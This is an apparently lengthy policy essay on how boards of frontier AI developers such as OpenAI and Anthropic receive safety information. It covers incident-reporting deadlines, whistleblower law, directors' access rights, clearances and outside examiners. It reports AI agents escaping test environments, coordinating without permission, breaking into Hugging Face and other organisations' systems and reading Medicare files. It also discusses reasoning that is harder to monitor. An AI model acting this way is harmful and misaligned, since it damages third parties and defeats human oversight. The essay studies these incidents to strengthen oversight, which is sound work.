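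OpenAI has not said publicly when its directors first heard of either incident. In the Hugging Face case, they probably heard soon after the company traced the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July notice that it was regularly briefing the SSC on the new controls, and a spokesperson said a few days later that the committee was overseeing the review (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

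By then the attack was over, so it matters more when the committee heard about the May internet connections or the 5 July security incident, if it heard about either before the attack. The technical report says only that the response teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" and that the SSC provides independent oversight. In the Medicare case, the SSC could have learned of the breach in August, when the security team recorded it, or more than a month later from the news.

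### What should reach the committee, and how fast

Part-time directors can't read about every incident. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more. The committee needs a short list of reportable events that an engineer on duty can recognise without judging how dangerous they are.

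OpenAI is working on something similar. In its technical report, it promises to set triggers based on severity for events such as attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and evasion of other companies' security. It also promises to decide who can pause work and who must join the response. But the plan includes no deadline for informing directors.

OpenAI's public disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dates from September. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, employees who notice a model behaving badly report it to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate. Someone outside those leaders' chain of command should be able to notice if they wrongly dismiss a report. Sending a copy of every report to internal audit would make that possible with little extra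 work.

The two cases, together with the employees' emails, support deadlines like these:

| Event | When the committee should hear | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment, or agents coordinate without permission | Within 24 hours of the first sign | OpenAI opened a security incident six days before the Hugging Face attack began |
| Evidence suggests that an agent entered someone else's system | The same day, as should the victim | OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found the evidence, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia |
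| An executive rejects a written safety warning | Within three days, with the original warning attached | Two employees' emails led to no new safeguards |
| A serious incident prompts a search for similar ones | Within 30 days, for the first results | OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach 23 days after it traced the Hugging Face attack |

On this schedule, the committee would have learned of the 5 July security incident by the next day, before the tests resumed on 7 July. Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach about four weeks sooner.

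Notice within 24 hours is too slow to stop an attack in progress. At Hugging Face, the agents went from their first commands on one server to administrative control of several systems in less than 13 hours. The engineer on duty must therefore be able to halt the test without waiting for the committee.

The sender should also have to confirm that someone has received the notice. OpenAI's email to Australia would have met a deadline that only required the notice to be sent. To confirm that the committee has received it, the sender could phone the chair, and then another member if the chair doesn't answer.

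Managers have reasons to wait before telling directors: early reports are often wrong, an alarming one can cause an expensive and unnecessary stop, and lawyers may dislike putting warnings in writing. But a first notice can be so short that a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of each director's time. It needs to cover what happened, what is still unknown, what staff have stopped and when the next report will come.

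Existing deadlines are looser and are mostly for informing people other than the directors. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to an Australian official's email in the tabled documents, OpenAI aims to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Without a separate deadline for informing the board, a director could first learn of an incident from a press release.

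### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Deadlines don't help if employees are afraid to report, or if the manager who should pass on the warning is the problem. In those cases, staff need a way to reach directors, and sometimes outside examiners, without going through their managers. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in autumn 2026 shows how badly such reporting can go when a company and its staff disagree about the rules.

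The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the former co-lead on safety cases. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning humans can't monitor.

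On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation in the Hindustan Times, says the company suspected the three researchers of giving an outside safety researcher secrets about its models' designs. According to Balesni, investigators identified the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face logs. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

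Each gave a different account of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Balesni wrote that he heard he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He says the company had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. He had also discussed the proposal with a board member. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

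OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement that Financial Express reproduced, its research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each had violated policies more than once. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case.

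The researchers sent their letter of 8 October to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside examiners, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak and colleagues also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said nobody at the company had raised the rumour with them. OpenAI's research leaders replied in public the next day, and an internal memo said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

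Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the researchers are defending their own conduct and OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, which an employer may have good reasons to keep private. But the SSC could check what OpenAI had told Korbak and Balesni in advance about whom they could talk to, on what subjects and by what means. The company says its policies were clear. The letter says that staff were still working out the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. If the instructions were in writing, the committee could read them and check whether they came before the conversations.

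### A rule for talking to directors and examiners

The rule for sharing information with directors can be broad. Any employee could contact any member of the safety committee about a safety concern without asking permission or telling a manager. Employees could include trade secrets and hazardous findings, since directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality and already have a broad legal right to see its records. Privileged advice, customer data and classified material need more care, so employees would tell the committee only that such a document exists and let the committee request it.

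Some employees would misuse such a channel to pursue ordinary disputes with their managers, and the directors could end up reading complaints about office politics. Internal audit could sort the messages first, as long as it sent the committee a list of everything it had set aside.

The rule for sharing information with outside examiners needs to be narrower, because a competitor could gain a great deal from a leaked model design. The company should name the people at the examiner who may receive information, the subjects staff may discuss with them, and a short list of exceptions, so that employees can talk freely about everything else. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, for example, staff may share information except in listed categories such as model architectures.

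The rule should also say which messaging services staff may use and how long they must keep the messages. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. A written policy could have settled this disagreement before anyone was dismissed.

Employees will meet cases that the rule doesn't cover, especially during an emergency, so a named person should answer their questions in writing within a working day. The company may tighten the rule after an incident, but it should not apply the new version to earlier conversations. It should not dismiss an employee just for an honest mistake that they report promptly. If it dismisses someone under the rule, it should give them written reasons that identify the information and the occasion, and send the committee a copy if the person worked on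 safety.

A clear rule would also help the company, because an employee who leaked a model's design could no longer argue that nobody had explained the limits.

### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with similar safety duties who can investigate or correct the problem. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

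The largest developers must also give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If a dismissed employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, for legitimate reasons.

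These rules leave out many people who might see trouble first. They cover only employees with safety duties, which excludes contractors and may exclude an engineer who notices strange traffic while maintaining servers. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and dangerous AI development is often lawful.

SB 53 also doesn't list outside examiners or journalists among the people to whom an employee can safely report. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for the way he talked to METR, this part of the law would probably not have protected those conversations. The law may not protect even a report to a single director. The board as a whole has authority over every employee, but one director acting alone may not count as "a person with authority" over the employee who writes to her.

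The threshold for danger is high as well. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An agent reading files on a Medicare statistics portal falls far short of that threshold. An employee who reported it would be safer arguing that the company had broken its own published framework, which violates SB 53 regardless of the damage.

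The quarterly schedule is also too slow for an emergency. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders advised against stopping the tests. A report that an employee filed through the anonymous channel that day could lawfully have taken until late September to reach the directors, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

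## What directors may see, and what can be withheld from them

Some directors may not see a warning that reaches the board, for example because they lack a security clearance, are foreign nationals, or own part of a competitor. Directors can ask for more information than managers send them, and Delaware law mostly supports them when they do.

### The right to look

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets any director examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the role. If the company refuses, the director can go to court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. Under the statute's current text, in Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders*, shareholders have to prove that their purpose is proper, and they need clear and convincing evidence to get most records outside a fixed list. A director who hears about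 an escaped AI agent could therefore ask for network logs and engineers' messages that shareholders would struggle to obtain.

A director still can't demand everything. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* cites a 2016 case, *Chammas v. NavLink*, in advising directors to ask for what they need, because a request for all communications may include everyday exchanges that the right doesn't cover. The court can also attach conditions to access. At a frontier developer, it might let a director read a model's design in a secure room but not copy it.

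Directors don't lose the right to inspect company records because they are in a dispute with the company. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza company Papa John's, demanded records about his own removal as chief executive, and a court ordered the company to produce some of them (Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors’ Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation* (2019)).

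Mixed motives don't end a director's right to information either. In a decision published by Delaware Courts, a director had refused to answer questions about a state investigation into Medicaid fraud at his company. The judicial officer recommended that he, rather than the company, bear the burden of proof. He met it by showing that his main purpose was proper, although he had others. The recommended order would give him certain materials that the other directors receive.

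### Three exceptions

In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, the best-known account of the rule, the Delaware judge Laster (2013) called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered". Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of its largest shareholder. His fellow directors were preparing to transfer a Miami hotel to companies that one of them controlled. When Kalisman asked, the company's lawyers said no deal was under consideration. On a Friday in March 2013, they told him the board would vote on one the next day, and he received more than 450 pages of documents.

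The other directors outvoted Kalisman, and when he sued, they tried to keep the company's legal advice from him. Laster ruled that they could not withhold legal advice given before the Saturday meeting, because all directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers. He also described three exceptions that apply to privileged material.

A director can agree in advance to receive less information, for example as a condition of joining the board. Delaware's courts have not fully settled how much of their duty directors can give up this way.

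The board can also openly form a committee without the director, and the committee can then take confidential advice from its own lawyers. The law is unsettled on how much the committee must tell the other directors while it works, and whether it can keep its papers from them afterwards. National Law Review's *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors' Right to Access Corporation Information* describes a case in which a director affiliated with the controlling shareholder got most of what they asked for, but not the committee's exchanges with its lawyers.

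Finally, the board can withhold legal advice on a matter once the director and the company are clearly opponents in it. This applies only if the director knows about the conflict, as McCarter & English's *Corporate Directors and Their Designating Stockholders Are Reaffirmed as Joint Clients* points out. In Kalisman's case, the conflict had probably begun before the Saturday meeting, but Laster refused to count it from any earlier than that because the other directors had hidden what they were doing.

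Fear that a director will leak information is not a good enough reason to withhold it. Laster wrote that the company can sue a director who misuses information, though concrete evidence of a plan to misuse it might justify a refusal. The threat of a lawsuit works well enough for a hotel deal but protects a frontier developer less, because damages can't undo what a competitor has learned about how a model works. The company would probably do best to ask for conditions on how the director reads the material, since a court is more likely to grant those than a ban.

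The risk of a leak is highest when a director represents an investor. According to Laster, a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director who everyone understands to be its representative. In *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs Inc*, the parties litigated whether a court could forbid a director to share records with the half-owner that had put him on the board. Before a developer offers a board seat to an investor with its own AI business, the two should agree in writing on whether the director may share information with the investor. SpaceX already has this problem because its board includes an executive at Google, although it is a Texas company and Delaware's cases don't bind it.

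### Secrets the company makes itself

Developers restrict their most valuable secrets to short lists of employees. Intelligence agencies call information restricted this way a compartment. Few people need to know exactly how a new model works, so it is sensible to keep its design in a compartment. But the managers who keep the list could leave the directors off it.

*In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard, 2020) dealt with a similar attempt to withhold information from directors. Two WeWork directors, acting as a special committee, had sued the company's main investor, SoftBank, for dropping a plan to buy up to $3 billion of WeWork's shares. The board then appointed two temporary directors to a second committee, which concluded that the first had no authority to sue. The original two directors asked to see managers' communications with their lawyers about setting up the second committee, but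 managers refused, claiming legal privilege. Bouchard ruled that managers can't on their own keep the company's privileged information from a director. Only the board or one of its committees can decide to withhold it from a director who has become the company's opponent, and WeWork's board had made no such decision.

If managers can't withhold legal advice from directors, even though the law protects it unusually well, they presumably can't withhold a model's design either, though no court seems to have decided that question. Still, a chief executive who wants to keep such information from directors should get the board to vote openly for the restriction.

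The board can make such compartments safer by limiting what goes into them. Suppose a developer has a new training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder to follow, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra. Directors need to know how much of the reasoning humans can still read, how testers measured this, and what the monitors now miss, but they don't need the details of the method. If managers put all of this in one compartment, directors lose access to the safety information as well as the trade secret.

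Every director should also have a list of the compartments, with a one-line description of each, the person responsible and an expiry date. At least two directors who don't work for the company should have full access to each compartment, so that no one has to judge it alone. A director who sees the entry "new reasoning method, 14 people, no independent directors" would know to ask why no independent director has access.

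### Security clearances and exclusion resolutions

A board can lift the company's own limits on what directors may see, but it can't give them access to information the government has classified. Companies that handle classified information for the US government must follow the industrial security rules in Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can't apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a company that already has clearance must sponsor it, and the government then examines both the company and the people who run it.

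Three officials must be eligible for access to classified information: the senior management official, who is usually the chief executive; the facility security officer, who runs the protection of classified material; and the official responsible for insider threats. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that supervises contractors' security, adds the chair of the board, or a majority of the directors if there is no chair (DCSA, 2024). The government decides whether each remaining director needs a clearance. Even directors with clearances may see only what they need to know for the classified work.

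A director without a clearance can stay on the board if the board passes an exclusion resolution. Under the rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the board must declare that the director will not need or have access to classified information and isn't in a position to "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. A board can instead exclude someone only from higher classification levels, such as Top Secret. NRC's *Key personnel* contains a similar rule for companies that handle classified nuclear information.

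The second declaration is hard to reconcile with a safety committee's veto. If an intelligence agency uses a model and an uncleared director can vote to stop it, that director can affect the classified work. The government might then require every committee member to hold a clearance, or managers might use the resolution to argue that uncleared members shouldn't vote on the model. Before passing the resolution, the board should ask the agency whether every member must be cleared or only those who vote on the model.

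New members can be easier to accommodate. The rules let a board temporarily exclude a director whose clearance is pending, and the wording for that resolution leaves out the claim about the director's influence.

The same rules require the senior management official to stay fully informed about classified operations and forbid delegating accountability for them. That makes sense for protecting secrets, but it can leave the chief executive as the only person who knows both the classified findings and the business plans, while most of the board knows only the plans.

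The government clears related companies separately, which creates a further problem for a company with more than one board. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation, while the Group builds the models. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, so a clearance for the Group might not let them read a classified finding about one of the Group's models, even if each had a personal clearance.

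### Boards with foreign owners

The government has long experience of running boards on which some members can't see everything, because foreign companies own many American defence contractors. It asks whether a foreign interest could use its power over the company to reach classified information or harm classified work. The ability to influence the choice of a single director can be enough. eCFR describes the main arrangements:

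| Arrangement | The foreign investor's position | What the board must do | Effect on the company's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Owns shares but can't choose a director | Certify every year that the investor is kept away from classified information | None stated |
| Security control agreement | Has a right to board seats, but not control | Include at least one outside director with a clearance | No limits |
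| Special security agreement | Controls the company, but can't have a majority of the board | Include outside directors with clearances | May need a government finding before it can see the most sensitive categories |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Gives up its votes, but can keep approval over steps such as a merger or sale | Seat government-approved US citizens, who vote the investor's shares | No limits |

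Outside directors must be US citizens living in the United States who have never been involved with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. That is stricter than the usual stock-exchange tests, under which a former employee can eventually count as independent.

Under the last three arrangements, the board must have a permanent Government Security Committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any company officers on the board who have security clearances. The committee makes sure that the company follows the security rules, investigates violations promptly and reports them. Managers need the chair's agreement to appoint or replace the facility security officer. The government meets the committee at least once a year, and the chair sends it an annual report that must describe every breach, including accidental ones. In model agreements from DSS,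 DCSA's predecessor, members also promise their "best efforts" to protect export-controlled information.

A developer without foreign owners could copy much of this arrangement for its safety committee. The chair's say over the security officer is especially useful because it stops managers from quietly replacing the person who tells the committee about violations. But a Government Security Committee exists to prevent leaks, and a company can keep a model secure while training it dangerously. A safety committee would need the same protections, but its job would be to oversee how models are trained.

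### Export controls in the boardroom

US export rules can also bar a foreign director from seeing unclassified information. The rules treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign person as an export, even if both people are in the United States. Technical data includes the information needed to design, build or operate items on the government's control lists, and it can take the form of drawings, instructions or software. The company may need a licence before showing this data to a foreign director.

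A security clearance rarely solves the problem for non-citizens. The government can give a non-citizen limited access to Confidential or Secret information, but only if the person has rare skills urgently needed for a contract and no suitable citizen is available. Even then, the person can't see nuclear weapons data or intelligence information. These limits also apply to permanent residents, even though export rules generally treat them as Americans.

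Defence contractors often use a technology control plan, with special badges, escorts and separate work areas, to limit foreign nationals to information the government has authorised. A board could similarly put controlled details in an annex to its papers and write the rest so that every director can use it. It should also apply for licences when a foreign director joins, because waiting for a licence during an emergency would leave that director out of the decision.

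Most of what directors need for safety decisions is probably not controlled. Nobody learns to build a weapon from the number of agents that escaped, the name of the executive who restarted the test or the percentage of attacks that a filter missed. A company that sends its foreign directors out for the whole discussion has therefore probably gone further than the law requires, and should have a lawyer identify which pages are controlled.

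### Four ways to inform the rest of the board

**A cleared subcommittee** is the only one of the four remedies that lets directors see the classified evidence and act on it. It should have at least three members who don't work for the company, including one who can judge a technical test. Before a crisis occurs, the board needs to give it the power to stop work, because directors without clearance can't sensibly vote on evidence they haven't seen. The subcommittee also needs at least one cleared staff member, or managers will be the only people who can explain the documents.

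The subcommittee should agree with the government in advance on what it may tell the other directors. The agreement should let it share at least the decision, the vote, the general type of danger, how certain the members are, and the date of the next review. Without such an agreement, members may be unsure whether they can even say that they disagreed, which is a known problem with secret briefings given to only a few legislators.

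This remedy gives the government some control over who oversees the company, because the government grants the clearances. An agency eager to use a new model could be slow to clear a sceptical candidate. This risk is plausible, since administration officials reportedly already distrust some safety reviewers because of their ideological leanings. The board can reduce the risk by putting several candidates forward at once and recording how long each application takes.

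If no suitable director can get a clearance in time, the board can hire a cleared adviser. The rules treat such a consultant as an employee for security purposes and generally allow access to classified material only on the company's premises. The directors should choose the adviser and set the fee, since an adviser who depends on the chief executive adds little. Uncleared directors could then ask the adviser whether the classified evidence supports what the managers have told them. Even a yes or no might reveal something secret, so the agency would have to approve the question first. The adviser has no vote and cannot make the directors act on a "no".

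The whole board, including foreign nationals, can receive a summary of a classified finding with a stated level of confidence, but the government has to approve the summary first. Under the industrial security rules, a paraphrase or restatement of classified information is itself classified, so the company can't make a finding safe to share by rewriting it.

The level of confidence matters because it describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. "The model probably can't help an attacker, with low confidence" may mean that someone tested it for one afternoon. With high confidence, it may mean that several teams spent a month trying to get such help from it and failed. Directors might reasonably release the model in the second case and order more tests in the first. Managers can still slant a summary by leaving things out, so a cleared person who didn't write it should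 confirm that it is fair.

An outside examiner who reports to the board is most useful when the information withheld from directors is the company's own secret. The examiner can study a secret training method and tell directors whether it weakens monitoring, without revealing how it works. Even a director with a conflict of interest can safely read that conclusion. But an examiner has no special right to classified information, and the company may have to withhold controlled data from the examiner's foreign staff.

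For classified findings, it is probably best for a subcommittee to decide and for the other directors to receive a summary. For trade secrets, most directors should see the evidence themselves, and those who can't should receive an examiner's report.

### A nine-member board

Suppose an AI developer incorporated in Delaware has nine directors. The chair, the chief executive and two independent directors are US citizens with security clearances and no conflicts of interest. A fifth director also has a clearance but owns a large stake in a competing developer. Two more are US citizens without clearances, and the last two are foreign nationals who live abroad.

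Government testers then find that the company's new model can attack a type of equipment used in power grids, and they classify the finding as Secret. The company wants to release the model in three weeks.

A Delaware board normally needs a majority of its members to hold a valid meeting, which here means five. Five directors have clearances, but one of them could profit from a delay and should step aside, as Christiano would on matters that overlap with his government work. That leaves four directors who may see the finding and have no conflict, too few to hold a board meeting by themselves. One of the four is the chief executive, whose launch they have to judge.

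The board should therefore have created a subcommittee earlier, by a resolution that all nine directors could read and vote on. Its members would be the chair and the two independent directors. The chief executive could brief them and answer questions, but not vote.

The board faces other decisions in the same month, and different directors have to stay out of each:

| Decision | Who may see the evidence | Who decides | What the others receive |
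|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the model after the classified finding | The chair, the chief executive and the two independent directors | The subcommittee of three | A summary that the government has approved |
| Whether to keep using a secret training method that is not export-controlled | Everyone except the director with the competing stake | Those eight | An examiner's conclusion about safety |
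| Whether to keep using the method if its details are export-controlled | The chair, the chief executive, the two independent directors and the two uncleared Americans | Those six | The same conclusion, with full details for the foreign directors once they have a licence |
| How to respond when an agent escapes from an unclassified test | All nine, with any training secrets removed from the conflicted director's copy | All nine | Nothing further |

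The lack of a clearance matters only for the first decision, and foreign nationality matters only for the first and third. If the company used one list of "trusted" directors for everything, three people would make decisions that six, eight or nine could make.

Under the resolution, any two of the subcommittee's three members can delay the release for 30 days, but all three must agree to let it go ahead. The rule favors delay because the company can release a model a month later but can't undo the harm from one that has already helped someone attack a power grid. Two directors out of nine could delay a valuable product by mistake, so the resolution requires them to give new reasons for every extension.

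In this case the subcommittee votes two to one for a 30-day delay. The five directors who may not see the finding are told that government testers are highly confident the model can attack one kind of critical equipment, that the company's engineers have moderate confidence in a new filter, and that outside testers will spend the 30 days trying to get past it. They aren't told which equipment, but they know enough to ask whether the testers are independent of the engineers and what the subcommittee would count as a failure.

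The other directors must tell the director with the competing stake that they have excluded her and why, because Delaware courts disapprove of secret exclusions. She could sell the stake. The uncleared Americans could apply for clearances, and under the rules they might get temporary ones while the government finishes its checks. The summary will probably remain the foreign directors' best available source.

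### Answering for what they could not see

The five directors who could not see the finding would probably not be held liable in court. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a board committee or on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. A claim that they ignored a warning would also require proof that they knew about it. This creates an awkward incentive, because a cautious director might prefer an exclusion resolution to a clearance so that she can't be accused of ignoring the finding.

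The protection is weaker if a director ignores signs that the arrangement itself has failed. She doesn't need a security clearance to see that the subcommittee hasn't met for six months, or that managers have suddenly started calling routine incident reports classified. If she knows of such signs and deliberately does nothing, she is closer to the bad faith that Delaware law punishes.

Outsiders would find any of this hard to prove. Shareholders can normally demand committee minutes, but not the classified parts, and the government can ask a judge to keep secret evidence out of a trial. As a result, both the shareholders challenging a decision and the cleared directors defending it may have trouble making their case, even when they are right.

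It is hard to say whether directors can honestly take responsibility for a decision whose grounds are hidden from them. One view is that they can't, and should refuse to vote for it. The usual reply is that directors always rely on other people, since they approve accounts without reading every invoice and few could check an aircraft engineer's calculations. But if those directors became suspicious, they could look at the invoices or hire another engineer. A director without security clearance has no similar way to check the hidden grounds, so relying on managers is less defensible here than it is for the accounts.

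A director outside the subcommittee who hasn't read the evidence can still answer for how the board arranged the decision. She voted on who would sit on the subcommittee, what it could stop, who would advise it and what it had to report. If she voted for three people who owed their seats to the chief executive, she shares the blame for what they approved. She can also refuse to approve a release herself and insist that the subcommittee decide, so that the minutes don't show nine directors endorsing evidence that at most four of them had read.

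The three members of the subcommittee should have to answer for the decision itself, even if that takes years. They can write down what they read, how they voted and why, and keep that classified record where the government allows. Later members with clearances could compare it with what the model went on to do. If the government declassifies the finding, the rest of the board could read it too.

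## Agreements with outside examiners

An outside examiner can check evidence that directors may not see or don't have time to read, but only as far as its agreement with the developer allows. The developer usually chooses the examiner and decides what access to offer. If the board leaves the negotiation to managers, the managers will set the terms for an inspection of their own work.

### The September pledges and what followed

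On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI and made embedded examiners the first step of his plan. The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give examiners employee-level access. Turning these pledges into agreements took longer. According to the Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what examiners could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, although Anthropic became more open during the talks.

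Anthropic announced its terms for outside examiners on 15 October and is developing three tiers of access. An examiner in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. One in the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier adds access close to an employee's. METR is so far the only examiner in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

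SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic is also working out an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, that covers model evaluations and adversarial testing.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of examiners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are brief, the examiners can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed also called the agreements a retreat. OpenAI describes them as a first phase, with more embedded work to come, so the later agreements will better show whether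 it is keeping the pledge.

### Scope and time

The board should first settle which questions the examiner will answer. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models, including that training didn't reward them for subverting their developers' intentions and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

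Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. A safety committee probably needs that check more than any other, because it approves work assuming that staff will follow the rules. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices, incidents and model risks.

A narrow question can get a definite answer. Apollo could show that one of its four claims is false, whereas an examiner asked only to "assess safety" can write a report too vague to be proved wrong. But a narrow question also lets the company steer the examiner away from problems. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its alignment assessment with METR was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A board could set a few questions and reserve a quarter of the examiner's time for whatever the examiner thinks most important after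 getting access.

The examiner also needs enough time. OpenAI at first gave two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It later invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the examiners themselves disclosed that they relied on the agents and that the agents' judgement was worse.

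Later engagements are longer, with six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. A fixed end date still gives managers a reason to deliver awkward evidence late, so the agreement should extend the engagement by a day for each day the company is late. If the committee wants to use the findings in a decision about a release or a training run, it should postpone the decision until the examiner reports.

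### Access and private interviews

A developer can list what an examiner may see, or allow access to everything except listed exclusions. OpenAI used the first method with Transluce, which has access to models, safety documents and researchers that the company has approved in advance. Under the second method, Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

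The difference matters when an examiner comes across something unexpected. Suppose a METR researcher at Anthropic hears of a log that records agents' failed attempts to reach the internet. She can read it unless someone shows that it falls under an exclusion. A Transluce researcher would have to ask OpenAI for a similar log, and may never learn that it exists.

Even short exclusions can cover important evidence. METR can't read customers' conversations, so it can't measure for itself how often people misuse Claude. A model's architecture may also affect how much of its reasoning humans can monitor. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because METR's staff may also work with other developers, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify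 it. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. A board should require managers to explain each refusal in writing and send the safety committee a copy.

METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI, however, selects which employees Apollo can speak with, so managers could leave out an engineer who thinks the tests are too easy. The examiner should be able to invite anyone who worked on the system, without telling managers who accepted.

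Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI attests to the information, meaning formally confirms it, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a test before an internal launch. Apollo can check the test records for a gap and report any it finds. If the records are unclear, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the team skipped the test. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

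The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, and an attestation would be stronger evidence than one person's memory. But readers who learn of a refusal can't tell whether Apollo asked about something serious. The request could also expose the engineer if only three people knew about the skipped test. Apollo could instead send such requests to the safety committee or internal audit, which could check the facts without telling her manager who raised them.

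Preparing material for an outside examiner can reveal problems before the examiner reads any of it. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed that its scan had missed a set of them, and it found a fourth break-in in that set. Anthropic disclosed this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

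### Security

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. One examiner may work with several competitors, and its staff may later take jobs with one of them. A small nonprofit examiner is also an attractive target for thieves who can't break into the developer itself. METR's *Updates* page discloses two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and someone later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case.

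OpenAI took strict precautions from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested its system for monitoring agents. Each nonprofit sent one researcher. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could still read internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff.

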